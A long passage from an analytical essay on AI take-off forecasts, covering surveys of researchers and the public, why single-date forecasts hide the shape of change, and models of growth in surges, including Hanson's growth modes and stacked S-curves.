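The median answer was "about even", as in 2016 and 2022, but only narrowly, since 47% chose one of the two lowest options. Three quarters of the researchers chose something other than "about even", and doubters clearly outnumbered believers, so it would be misleading to say that researchers think the odds are fifty-fifty. Grace and colleagues reasonably conclude that the median participant did not overall expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

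Another 298 people estimated the chance that technology worldwide would improve dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, after high-level machine intelligence. Their median estimates were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, both higher than the figures for superintelligence. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the difference probably comes from the questions rather than from who answered them. One possible explanation is that a great many machines of roughly human ability could speed up research without any of them being superintelligent. Someone who thinks this might expect the world to change very fast while superintelligence stays decades away.

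Each of these people answered only one of the three questions, so nobody can check whether those who accepted the explosion argument also expected superintelligence within two years.

### Questions about pace

Forecasters also publish figures on "rapid" progress that are easy to mistake for forecasts of take-off. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about several scenarios for AI in 2030. It first reported that the experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. After a critic objected, it corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP* to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world most resembles the rapid scenario.

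An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of colleagues will call it rapid would give the same answer as an expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone will call it rapid. Even a true 23% probability would describe how far AI gets by 2030, not whether it gets there in one jump or through years of small steps.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a more suitable question about how long superintelligence will take to arrive after a "weak" AGI. Forecasters estimate the gap directly instead of giving two dates to subtract, and they can distinguish a gap of three weeks from one of twenty months. However, the forecasters are self-selected. Weak AGI is also much easier to achieve than a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people, so a person with consistent expectations should give a longer gap on Metaculus than to AI Impacts.

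### Researchers in 2025 and 2026

The AI Impacts surveys up to 2023 predate AI agents that could do much programming by themselves. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a gradual path in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research projects, and eventually runs the whole research cycle. They disagreed about what would happen after that.

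Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path through small improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas, and were more sceptical about explosive growth. Company researchers also disagreed among themselves. One compared self-improving AI to an event horizon, beyond which nothing is visible. Another criticised the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and considered the process "much more gradual", since it was already happening.

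The interviews had no fixed question on how many years a take-off would last, so they don't update the 10% figure. Field and colleagues found the 182 people they invited partly by searching for papers on intelligence explosions and partly through recommendations, so the sample favours people who already find the subject worth discussing.

Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep an AI to themselves if it could do AI research. If companies do this, a take-off could seem sudden to everyone except their staff, who might have watched two years of steady improvement before a release.

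A more recent poll suggests that some researchers think the take-off has started, though they may not call it that. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online in the first nine days of October 2026. Of these, 22.3% think AGI already exists, but only 5.9% think superintelligence does. So at least 16% believe that AI has reached human level but hasn't yet gone far beyond it.

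Cybernews also asked about AI that improves itself with little human involvement, and 26.2% think it already exists. At least a fifth of the researchers therefore think self-improving AI exists but superintelligence doesn't, so they can't believe that self-improvement leads to superintelligence within days.

Some of the same researchers seem to expect a surge. Besides those who said AGI already exists, 43.7% thought it would arrive within five years, and 52.4% of all respondents thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough. If nobody chose both "already exists" and "needs a breakthrough", at least 18% expect both the breakthrough and AGI within five years, though that is only about 19 of the 103 respondents.

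### Comparing lay people with experts

The AIMS medians show no gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, while the experts gave a 10% chance of the step happening within two years. This difference doesn't show that the public expects a much harder take-off, because the AIMS respondents gave dates for undefined terms and the experts gave probabilities for defined ones.

Surveys allow closer comparisons between experts and non-experts on other questions, such as when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter on American public opinion by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who collected forecasts from AI experts and non-experts. The median expert forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, and the median non-expert forecast the same chance by 2039. In the centre's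 own survey, people with degrees in computer science or engineering gave somewhat later dates than other members of the public, but earlier dates than AI researchers had given in other surveys.

In those years, people with more technical knowledge tended to give later dates. The difference may have shrunk since, because researchers now give much earlier dates. The difference is in when they expect a take-off to start, not how long they expect it to last.

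Rainie and Anderson asked the public and experts some of the same questions, including one on AI's effect by 2040 on "reducing wealth inequalities in society". Among the public, 37% expected a more negative than positive effect, compared with 70% of the experts. Much of the difference comes from the 30% of the public who chose "not sure", an answer that doesn't appear in the experts' results. Without them and the few who refused to answer, the public's figure rises to 54%. The experts were not a random sample, and Rainie and Anderson label that part of their work non-scientific. Still, both groups were far more likely to expect AI to worsen inequality than to reduce it.

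### Tomasik's chart

In 2014, Brian Tomasik, a writer who had spent four years as a software engineer at Microsoft, published an informal chart on his website Reducing Suffering. It plots how hard a take-off various named people expected against how long they had worked on commercial software. The chart now covers 23 people, from Elon Musk and Bill Gates to programmers little known outside their field.

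People with long careers in software tended to expect a soft take-off. Matt Mahoney, who had written software for a living for 30 years, thought automating all paid work would cost a quadrillion dollars or take decades of global effort. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who are much more worried about a hard take-off, had little or no commercial experience. There were exceptions, such as Richard Loosemore, who had first written commercial software 32 years earlier but still expected a rapid rise to superintelligence.

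Perhaps people who build large systems learn how slowly everything goes. Tomasik gives several reasons to distrust the chart, which he put together in a few hours. He mostly chose people whose views he already knew. Also, a few years in software may teach most of what there is to learn, so another twenty may make little difference. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy objected that being close to a subject can hide the big picture, and cited the Uber drivers he had met who weren't worried about self-driving cars.

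The individual points are also unreliable. Gates spent about 33 years at Microsoft, but Tomasik counted only about 20 of them because Gates spent much of that time on business. Ben Goertzel, who runs AGI companies, wrote in 2011 that his own kind of AI very probably had what a hard take-off needs, but in 2014 he wrote that a "semi-hard" take-off lasting a few years was far more likely. Tomasik placed Musk on the hard side partly because Musk expected human-level AI within a few years, but Tomasik notes on the same page that when a take-off starts doesn't show how fast it will be. Age might also explain the pattern, since Tomasik describes the people who favour a soft take-off as somewhat older.

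Tomasik checked his chart against the survey by Müller and Bostrom. For the two-year question, the mean answer was 19% and the standard deviation was 24 points, so a bell curve would put about 16% of respondents above 43%. He doubted that the answers followed a bell curve, and he was right, because the same curve would put about a fifth of respondents below zero.

### Two sets of odds from 2021

Few well-known participants in the debate have given probabilities for a soft or hard take-off. In an online discussion in 2021, Christiano gave a 70% chance to a soft take-off and 30% to a hard one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave the reverse.

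Even these odds depend on the definition. Kokotajlo explained that he meant the words in their intuitive sense. On Christiano's test, which is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, he would have put a fast take-off at about 85%. Another participant, trying to represent Yudkowsky, said a slow result on that test might be unlikely because AI short of superintelligence has to be good enough to double the world economy, companies have to use it widely, regulators have to let them, and superintelligence has to not arrive during the four years this takes. Another guess at Yudkowsky's odds was 5% soft, 80% hard and 15% something else.

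Christiano may no longer hold his 2021 view. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This doesn't contradict his earlier odds, since a soft take-off could also end in loss of control, but it would be unwise to quote the 70% as his current estimate.

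## What is lost when a forecast is a single date?

If a pollster asks for the one year in which AI will transform the world, someone who expects AI to take over human work gradually could honestly give any of several very different years.

### One curve, many dates

A logistic curve is a common way to describe gradual change. It looks like a stretched S, because growth starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again near a ceiling. If $p$ is the share of paid tasks that AI can do in year $t$, then

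$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t-m)}}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint, when AI can do half of all tasks, and $k$ is the steepness. Solving for $t$ gives the date at which AI reaches any chosen share:

$$t = m + \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the midpoint is the start of 2035 and the steepness is 0.3 a year, the share reaches 90% about 7.3 years after the midpoint. At 90%, $p/(1-p)$ is 9, and its natural logarithm is about 2.2. Dividing that by 0.3 gives 7.3 years.

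| Share of tasks AI can do | Date |
|---|---|
| 10% | Late 2027 |
| 50% | Start of 2035 |
| 90% | Spring 2042 |
| 99% | Spring 2050 |

All four dates come from one belief, though the first and last are nearly 23 years apart. The share rises by at most about 7.5 percentage points a year. A journalist would probably call this person an enthusiast after hearing only the 2027 answer, but might call them a sceptic after hearing only the 2050 answer.

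People with very different beliefs can also give the same date. With a steepness of 10 and the same midpoint, AI goes from 10% of tasks to 99% in about eight months. Someone who expects that will say that AI reaches half of all tasks in 2035. Someone who expects AI to jump to 40% in 2028, stall for years, and then slowly pass half in 2035 will give the same answer.

The curve is invented, but measured progress on some kinds of work does look gradual. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The researchers found little sign of "crashing waves", meaning abrupt jumps on narrow sets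 of tasks, but a good deal of steady, broad improvement.

A rise from 60% to 70% in fifteen months implies a logistic curve with a steepness of about 0.35 a year, close to the invented 0.3. But two rounded figures are weak evidence for a curve. The success rate on text-based tasks is also not a share of all paid work, which includes laying bricks and lifting patients. Mertens and colleagues expect that, if recent trends continue, AI will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally acceptable standard by 2030, with success rates of 88% to 97%. Someone thinking of office work could therefore give a much earlier date than someone thinking of all work, even if both expect a steady rise.

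### All tasks or all jobs

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers contain the largest gap of this sort. Besides asking when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, AI Impacts asks about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the years by which researchers saw an even chance of each:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
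|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio reports the latest dates, from 2024. Both dates have moved closer, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the new results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Jobs are made of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job soon after. For both questions, researchers had to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt, and ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. These definitions make it hard to read each row as a forecast in two stages, in which machines master every task by 2042 and need another 56 years to master whole jobs.

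*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) treats the two survey questions as different wordings of the same question. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi quotes the survey team as saying that they "do not know what accounts for this gap" and that it would seem to be a framing effect if both questions refer to the same event. Thezvi also considers whether researchers expect people to bar AI from at least one job. Some may, but anyone who answered on that basis ignored the instruction about adoption.

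The two questions were also set up differently. Researchers answered questions about particular occupations before the question about all occupations, and only the question about tasks asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who has just thought hard about replacing surgeons may well give a later date for the last occupation. The gap is therefore weak evidence that researchers expect stages, though it is still a strong reason to quote both years together.

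Even for a single definition, researchers in the 2023 survey gave different dates depending on how the question was worded. Half named the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen by a given year. In the first group, the median date for a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 20 years away. In the second group, the median chance was 30% after 20 years and reached 50% only after 40. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

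People who cite the survey usually simplify it further. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited it and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Citations can also change the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, repeats the 69-year gap but defines the earlier milestone as AI that can do most professions as well as a typical human. That definition comes from Müller and Bostrom's survey and is much easier to meet than the one AI Impacts used.

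In late July 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system", which has to pass a harder test, in October 2032. These are different events, but either date would be a truthful answer to someone asking when Metaculus forecasters expect AGI.

### Five thresholds in one survey

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked the same people about several thresholds. Their survey was completed by 164 attendees of three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They asked what percentage of paid human tasks AI could do at least as well as a typical human, and avoided terms such as "AGI" and "transformative AI". The median answers were 21.5% already, 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

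Respondents then gave dates for five thresholds. For three of them, a collection of specialised systems could share the work. The other two required a single, broadly capable system. These are the median answers, in years from 2018:

| Threshold | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems do 50% of tasks | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| Specialised systems do 90% | 10 | 25 | 50 |
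| One broad system does 90% | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| Specialised systems do 99% | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| One broad system does 99% | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Each row shows how unsure researchers were about one event, and each column shows how their dates change from one stage to the next. In the middle column, the even-chance date for specialised systems moves from 2028 to 2043 to 2068 as the threshold rises from half of all tasks to 99%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would have reported that researchers expected transformative AI within ten years if they had asked only about half of all tasks, and within fifty years if they had asked only about 99%.

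The medians also suggest that researchers expected the last tasks to be especially hard for AI. AI would need 15 years to get from 50% of tasks to 90%, and then 25 more to reach 99%. A logistic curve through the first two points would reach 99% about nine years earlier than the median forecast.

Whether people answered "never" also depended on the threshold. Fifteen people gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away, which the researchers counted as "never". All fifteen did so for both 99% thresholds, but only five did so for 50% of tasks. A survey that asked only about nearly complete automation would have recorded only "never" for the other ten, although they expected AI to be able to do half of all paid work eventually.

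The dates are now mainly of historical interest, and they depended on whom the team asked. People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and narrower ranges than the others.

### Unsure of the date, or expecting several

People might decline to name a year because they don't know when something will happen, or because they think it will happen in parts. Surveys often address the first reason by asking for a range of probabilities, but that doesn't help with the second.

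Suppose one person is sure that AI will follow the gradual curve above, while a second expects AI to go from almost no tasks to almost all of them within a month, but has little idea which month. The second person sees a 10% chance that the jump will have happened by late 2027, 50% by the start of 2035 and 90% by spring 2042. On a graph, these probabilities follow the same S-curve as the gradualist's predicted share of tasks.

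| Question | Confident gradualist | Unsure believer in a jump |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI be able to do half of all tasks? | 2035 | 2035, give or take many years |
| What share do you expect on average in 2030? | 18% | 18% |
| How likely is a share between 10% and 90% in 2030? | Certain | Almost impossible |
| How long will it take to get from 10% to 90%? | Nearly 15 years | Less than a month |

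The second row doesn't distinguish the two forecasters, even though its question seems to be about gradual change. The one who expects a jump sees an 18% chance that AI will be able to do nearly everything by 2030 and an 82% chance that it will be able to do nearly nothing, which averages out to 18%. Only their answers to the last two questions show where they disagree.

Published summaries of surveys have the same problem. Adamczewski advises against reporting only a median year, and suggests saying that researchers think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will become feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103. This range describes the uncertainty clearly better, but it doesn't show whether the transition would be slow, taking up most of those 55 years, or sudden, in some unknown year.

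Disagreement between people can also look like gradual change. When Adamczewski examined how likely researchers thought it was that all occupations would be automated by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster of answers near zero and another near certainty. The average of the two groups' forecasts rises smoothly from year to year even if nobody in either group expects a smooth transition.

### Three polls and their critics

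Members of an online forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, answered three polls that separated disruption from the arrival of advanced AI. They chose a year for AI that can do the intellectual tasks of human experts, a year for the singularity, and a year when the world gets "crazy". The pollster did not define "crazy" but gave examples such as unemployment above 20% in most countries, widespread political unrest, economic growth above 10% a year, or AI disrupting the respondent's own plans.

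The median years were 2035 for AGI, 2035 for "crazy" and 2038.5 for the singularity. The pollster put the gap between the medians for AGI and "crazy" at about one year, but found a gap of about three years after matching each person's two answers. The difference shows how subtracting one of a group's medians from another can mislead.

People did not even agree on the order of events. The pollster chose 2029 for "crazy", six years before AGI, partly because in an economic model, growth became very fast before AI could automate everything. The pollster took the singularity to mean that physical resources double every year or faster, and chose 2040 for it because that would first require better robots or molecular manufacturing.

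The forum's software offered 21 positions on a line and described a vote for 2029 as "70% 2026", so some members had to explain in the comments what they meant. One asked whether a crazy world counted if AI hadn't caused it. Another thought "crazy" would have to be split into several questions before anyone could judge a forecast of it.

The most thorough complaint came from a member who felt sure that AGI would not arrive by 2035 but had no idea how to choose a median year from a range of about 275 years. The member tried a random number generator, which gave 2158 and then 2083, and saw no reason to prefer either. Adding more events would not have helped, because the member was uncertain about when a single event would happen. The member could have given a clear answer if asked about the chance of AGI by 2035.

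### The case for single dates

A date can turn out to be wrong. I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century, and it didn't. Someone who says only that the change is already under way, or that it will come in waves, runs much less risk of being shown wrong.

Dates with probabilities are better still, because anyone can score them. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many questions, these scores show whose forecasts deserve attention.

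Single dates also make it possible to compare forecasts across groups and years. Between the last two AI Impacts surveys, researchers' date for machines that do every task shifted by five years. Nobody could have measured that shift from essays about gradual change.

But these merits come from defining the event, and a forecaster can define more than one event. "AI will transform the world in 2040" gives a single date, yet people would disagree about whether it had come true. The question in *Introducing LEAP* about a "rapid" scenario for 2030 also has a firm deadline, but it can be resolved only by the panel's own votes.

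### Several dates that can still be scored

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, three groups forecast results on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete. It measures a software task by the time a skilled person needs for it. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. Forecasters predicted the figure for the end of the year and the date at which it would reach eight hours:

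| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Median date for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups' end-of-year figures are nearly the same, but their dates for eight hours show that they expect very different things to happen next. If we had only the end-of-year figures, the groups would seem to agree.

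Taken together, the answers also seem to forecast a surge followed by a slowdown. The experts' medians imply that the figure will more than double in about eight months and then take at least three years to rise by a similar factor. The public's medians imply that it will double by the end of 2026 and then take another ten years to reach eight hours. However, people may have kept their first answer close to the 1.5 hours they started from. These forecasts can be tested soon, and METR had already added a newer model to its results on 8 May, before the survey closed.

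Members of the public can also answer several concrete questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of US adults and of staff at the AI company Anthropic, which published the results in October. In the survey, 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and more than half. Many lay people apparently expect AI to do something spectacular years before it can do most of their own job, and a single question about "transformation" would not have shown this.

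A questionnaire on the shape of change might use three events:

1. Experienced workers judge that AI can do half of a fixed list of paid tasks, physical ones included.
2. They judge that it can do 90% of the same list.
3. World output doubles within four years.

The first two events concern what AI can do, and the third concerns its effect on the world. For each event, respondents would give the years by which they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of it happening, or choose "never". They would then say how many years they expect between the first event and the second, with choices from "less than a month" to "more than 20 years". The confident gradualist would answer about seven years, while the unsure believer in a jump would answer less than a month. Pollsters could repeat the questions for the respondent's own country, since its dates may differ from the world's.

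Respondents would have to give ten answers instead of one, and many people find probabilities awkward. A poll of the public might therefore ask only for the even-chance years and the gap. A list of tasks drawn up in 2026 would also miss work that nobody does yet. But forecasters would learn much sooner how accurate they were, because the early events could be checked decades before the later ones.

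Pollsters would also need to publish the gap that each respondent expects between AGI and superintelligence, because separate totals can't show it. Playtech reports that 24.3% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey expected AGI within two years and that 20.6% expected superintelligence in six to ten years, but these may or may not be the same people.

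## Why might progress come in several surges?

For progress to come in several surges, something such as easy improvements or money has to run out and slow each surge, and something new has to start the next one. Some of the arguments for this pattern go back to the 1998 exchange about Vinge's singularity, in which two contributors rejected a single turning point for different reasons.

### Two replies to Vinge

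Max More was sure that AI would reach human level, but he doubted that anything dramatic would follow at once. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't managed to use it to make people much cleverer. An AI that thought like a person, only faster, would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. More borrowed Vinge's example of a dog that thinks very fast but still can't play chess. He thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, and might come in small steps.

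More's other argument applies even if superintelligence arrives suddenly. To change the world, a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations it dealt with. More noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." He returned to the subject in 2025 in the essays "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity".

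But More himself expected one surge, and his argument doesn't explain why there would be several. Slow institutions spread a change over a longer period, but they produce bursts only if something makes many of them adapt at the same time. One Astral Codex Ten reader suggested that recessions could do this.

The argument also depends on AI having to work through those institutions. Vinge thought it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure. He also expected new technologies to be so much better, and so easy to install, that people would adopt them even after investing heavily in the old ones. More conceded that physical change could be quick if advanced robots and nanotechnology came before superintelligence. He also thought that a few fast human-level minds would make little difference, while millions working together would bring "impressively swift improvements".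 Since software is easy to copy, the first few might become millions quite quickly.

Alexander Chislenko came closer to predicting several surges. He no longer believed in a single point after which development would accelerate without limit, and instead expected periods of accelerating growth in many areas. He argued that people watch whatever is growing fastest, which is often about to peak. They had focused on population until its growth slowed, then on energy use until that slowed too, then on expansion into space, and then on computer memory and speed. Each in turn had seemed to be what all of history was leading up to. He recalled making a similar projection with his son, calculating when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

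Vinge accepted the general point but thought computing was a special case, because powerful computers might lead to superhuman intelligence. Chislenko's comment had already partly answered this. He wrote that if computers can match a small insect today, computers with a million times the memory and speed may only give us "a lot of very fast insects". Going further would take better design methods. If he was right, progress would look like the "step function" that porkbrain predicted on Hacker News, with a new burst for each new method.

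### Hanson's growth modes

The clearest account of several singularities comes from Robin Hanson, who thinks at least two have already happened. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the early estimates come from guesses about population. Hanson divided history into "growth modes", long periods in which output doubles at a steady rate, separated by switches to a much faster rate. His preferred curve has three:

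| Mode | Time for output to double | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

World output has never doubled as fast as the 6.3 years in the last row, because the switch from farming to industry on this curve is so gradual that it was still only partway through in 2000, when output was doubling about every 15 years. Hanson's article for a wider audience, *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), used simpler figures of roughly 250,000, 900 and 15 years.

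Hanson attributes the steady periods to diminishing returns. Even a spectacular improvement to one part of a large economy helps the whole only slightly, and thousands of such improvements average out into smooth growth. He thinks even writing and computers were too small to change the growth rate. The rate changes when a new way of producing things grows much faster than everything else and doesn't slow down as it becomes large.

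Such a switch can look sudden even if it happens gradually. Suppose a new sector makes up 0.1% of the world economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. At first the whole economy grows by 3.1% a year, and nobody notices the difference. Growth reaches 5.6% a year after five years, 12% after seven and 45% after ten. People would probably remember the last few years as a surge, although the new sector grew at the same rate throughout.

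Farming sped up growth about 250 times and industry about 60 times. Hanson infers that after another such switch, the world economy might double in "a week to a month". Dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and three weeks. His range fits better with the 6.3-year doubling time from his earlier paper, which gives nine days to five and a half weeks. He thinks the most likely cause is machines that can replace human labour, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries.

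### How much can three cases support?

Three modes give only two switches, which is a very small sample. Hanson's main assumption is that the next speed-up will be a random draw from the same distribution as the last two. Even if that is right, the next speed-up has only a one-in-three chance of falling within his range of 60 to 250, because each of three random draws is equally likely to be the middle one.

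Hanson's 1998 paper adds an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. On his preferred curve, the three past speed-ups are then similar in size. If the next one matches any of them, the new doubling time would be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, an estimate he calls "remarkably precise". But the next speed-up has only an even chance of falling within the range of the past three. He also admits that brain size isn't directly comparable with economic output.

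The result also depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponentials, which matches the data almost as closely and gives a next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. An early version of the argument, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave a range of one month to four years, and the abstract of a later version says the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* proposes that the speed-ups are shrinking, from 250-fold to 60-fold to 15-fold, so the next doubling time would be about one year.

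Hanson checked his curves by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred curve predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the switch to industry forty years later than when fitted to the full data.

Recent growth has been slower than Hanson's preferred curve predicts. Farming and industry count equally on that curve in 2020, so growth that year should be the average of the two modes' rates, or between 5% and 6%. In an ordinary year today, it is about 3%. The online essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists world output as taking 20 years to double by 1960, 15 years to double again by 1975, 20 years for the next doubling, and more than 20 since. Growth therefore slowed while Hanson's curve has it speeding up.

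The older data may be too poor to support any of these curves. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a long informal review, calls most figures for growth before modern times "extremely unreliable". One influential set of estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The review mainly disputes a rival theory, that growth has accelerated continuously for thousands of years as the economy got bigger. It finds that a single switch to faster growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

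Some commenters defended continuous acceleration. One argued that a model with three separate exponentials has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is false, yet it fits badly after 1500, when the data are best. The figures in *Hyperbolic growth* support this objection. The first five doublings after AD 0 took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, which looks more like gradual acceleration than a sudden jump.

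Another commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* found that their own model of continuous acceleration didn't explain the Industrial Revolution well. They accepted that growth may come in episodes but knew of no simple equations that produce them. Without a theory, it's hard to say when the next episode will come or whether there will be one. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says it is "unclear how much weight" forecasters should put on any of this history, which seems right.

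Even if Hanson is right about the past, his pattern would put future surges very close together. Suppose each new growth mode is 100 times faster than the last and lasts for ten doublings, and the next one doubles output every two weeks. That mode would last 20 weeks, the one after it about a day and a half, the next about 20 minutes, and all the rest together about 12 seconds. An endless series of surges would mathematically fit into five months, though real economies would hit physical limits long before the series ended. People who expect several surges spread over this century need a different model, in which each surge ends because something runs out.

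### Stacked S-curves

One such model uses several of the logistic curves that described gradual change earlier. If a new technology starts to rise as the old one levels off, total progress is the sum of several such curves:

$$A(t) = \sum_{i} \frac{L_i}{1 + e^{-k_i(t - m_i)}}$$

$L_i$ is the total amount wave $i$ adds, and $m_i$ and $k_i$ are its midpoint and steepness, as before. A wave takes $4.4/k_i$ years to go from 10% to 90% of its final size.

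Whether people would notice separate surges depends on how long each wave takes compared with the gap between waves. In an invented example, three equal waves have their midpoints in 2030, 2040 and 2050. The table shows how fast total progress is in each year, as a percentage of everything the three waves will add:

| Year | Each wave takes 4 years | Each wave takes 22 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 9.2% a year | 2.5% a year |
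| 2035 | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| 2040 | 9.2% | 3.1% |
| 2045 | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| 2050 | 9.2% | 2.5% |

With four-year waves, progress is about thirty times faster at the height of a surge than halfway between two surges, and people living in 2035 might reasonably conclude that AI had stalled. With 22-year waves, the pace hardly varies, and nobody could tell from the total that there were three waves. For two equal waves, the slow patch between them disappears once each wave lasts more than about 1.7 times the gap, or about 17 years here. So showing that AI depends on a series of breakthroughs isn't enough to predict surges, because breakthroughs that each take long enough to work through produce a smooth rise.

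*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for scoring how far companies have changed through AI, uses three stacked waves: older machine learning and automation, then generative AI and agents, then autonomous systems. The paper argues that a single S-curve sets the ceiling too low, because each wave creates abilities that raise it. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI is about to level off. But the framework assumes there are three waves, so the paper isn't evidence that AI progress comes in three waves.

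AI research has had three booms since the 1950s, with two slumps between them, which is probably the best historical reason to expect surges. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) models these waves by fitting stacked S-curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. In this fit, the current wave grows fastest around 2024 and fades between about 2035 and 2040, unless there is a fundamental innovation. The paper concludes that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

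The conclusion doesn't really follow. Counting systems measures how busy the field is, and an excellent system adds no more to the count than a mediocre one. The data also stop a year before the supposed peak, and it's hard to estimate a curve's ceiling before it has clearly started to flatten. Most importantly, the condition "unless there is a fundamental innovation" excludes the next wave, which is what a forecaster would want to know about if progress comes in repeated waves.

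### Waves that multiply

METR had concluded that the length of task AI models could complete half the time was growing exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the growth might instead come from two waves, each with a ceiling. One is the basic language model, which improved as companies used more data and bigger models. The other is training models to reason step by step, which took off with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024.

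They multiplied the waves instead of adding them, because reasoning is of little use without a good basic model and greatly improves one that is already good. Long before its midpoint, an S-curve grows almost exponentially, and when several such curves are multiplied, their growth rates add up. As each curve passes its midpoint, it contributes less and less, so overall growth slows gradually and stops only after the last wave. Until then, the total can look roughly exponential, even though each curve has a ceiling.

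The fitted model puts the midpoint for basic language models in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve, with a midpoint in June 2025. They thought it at least plausible that progress would soon level off, but said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

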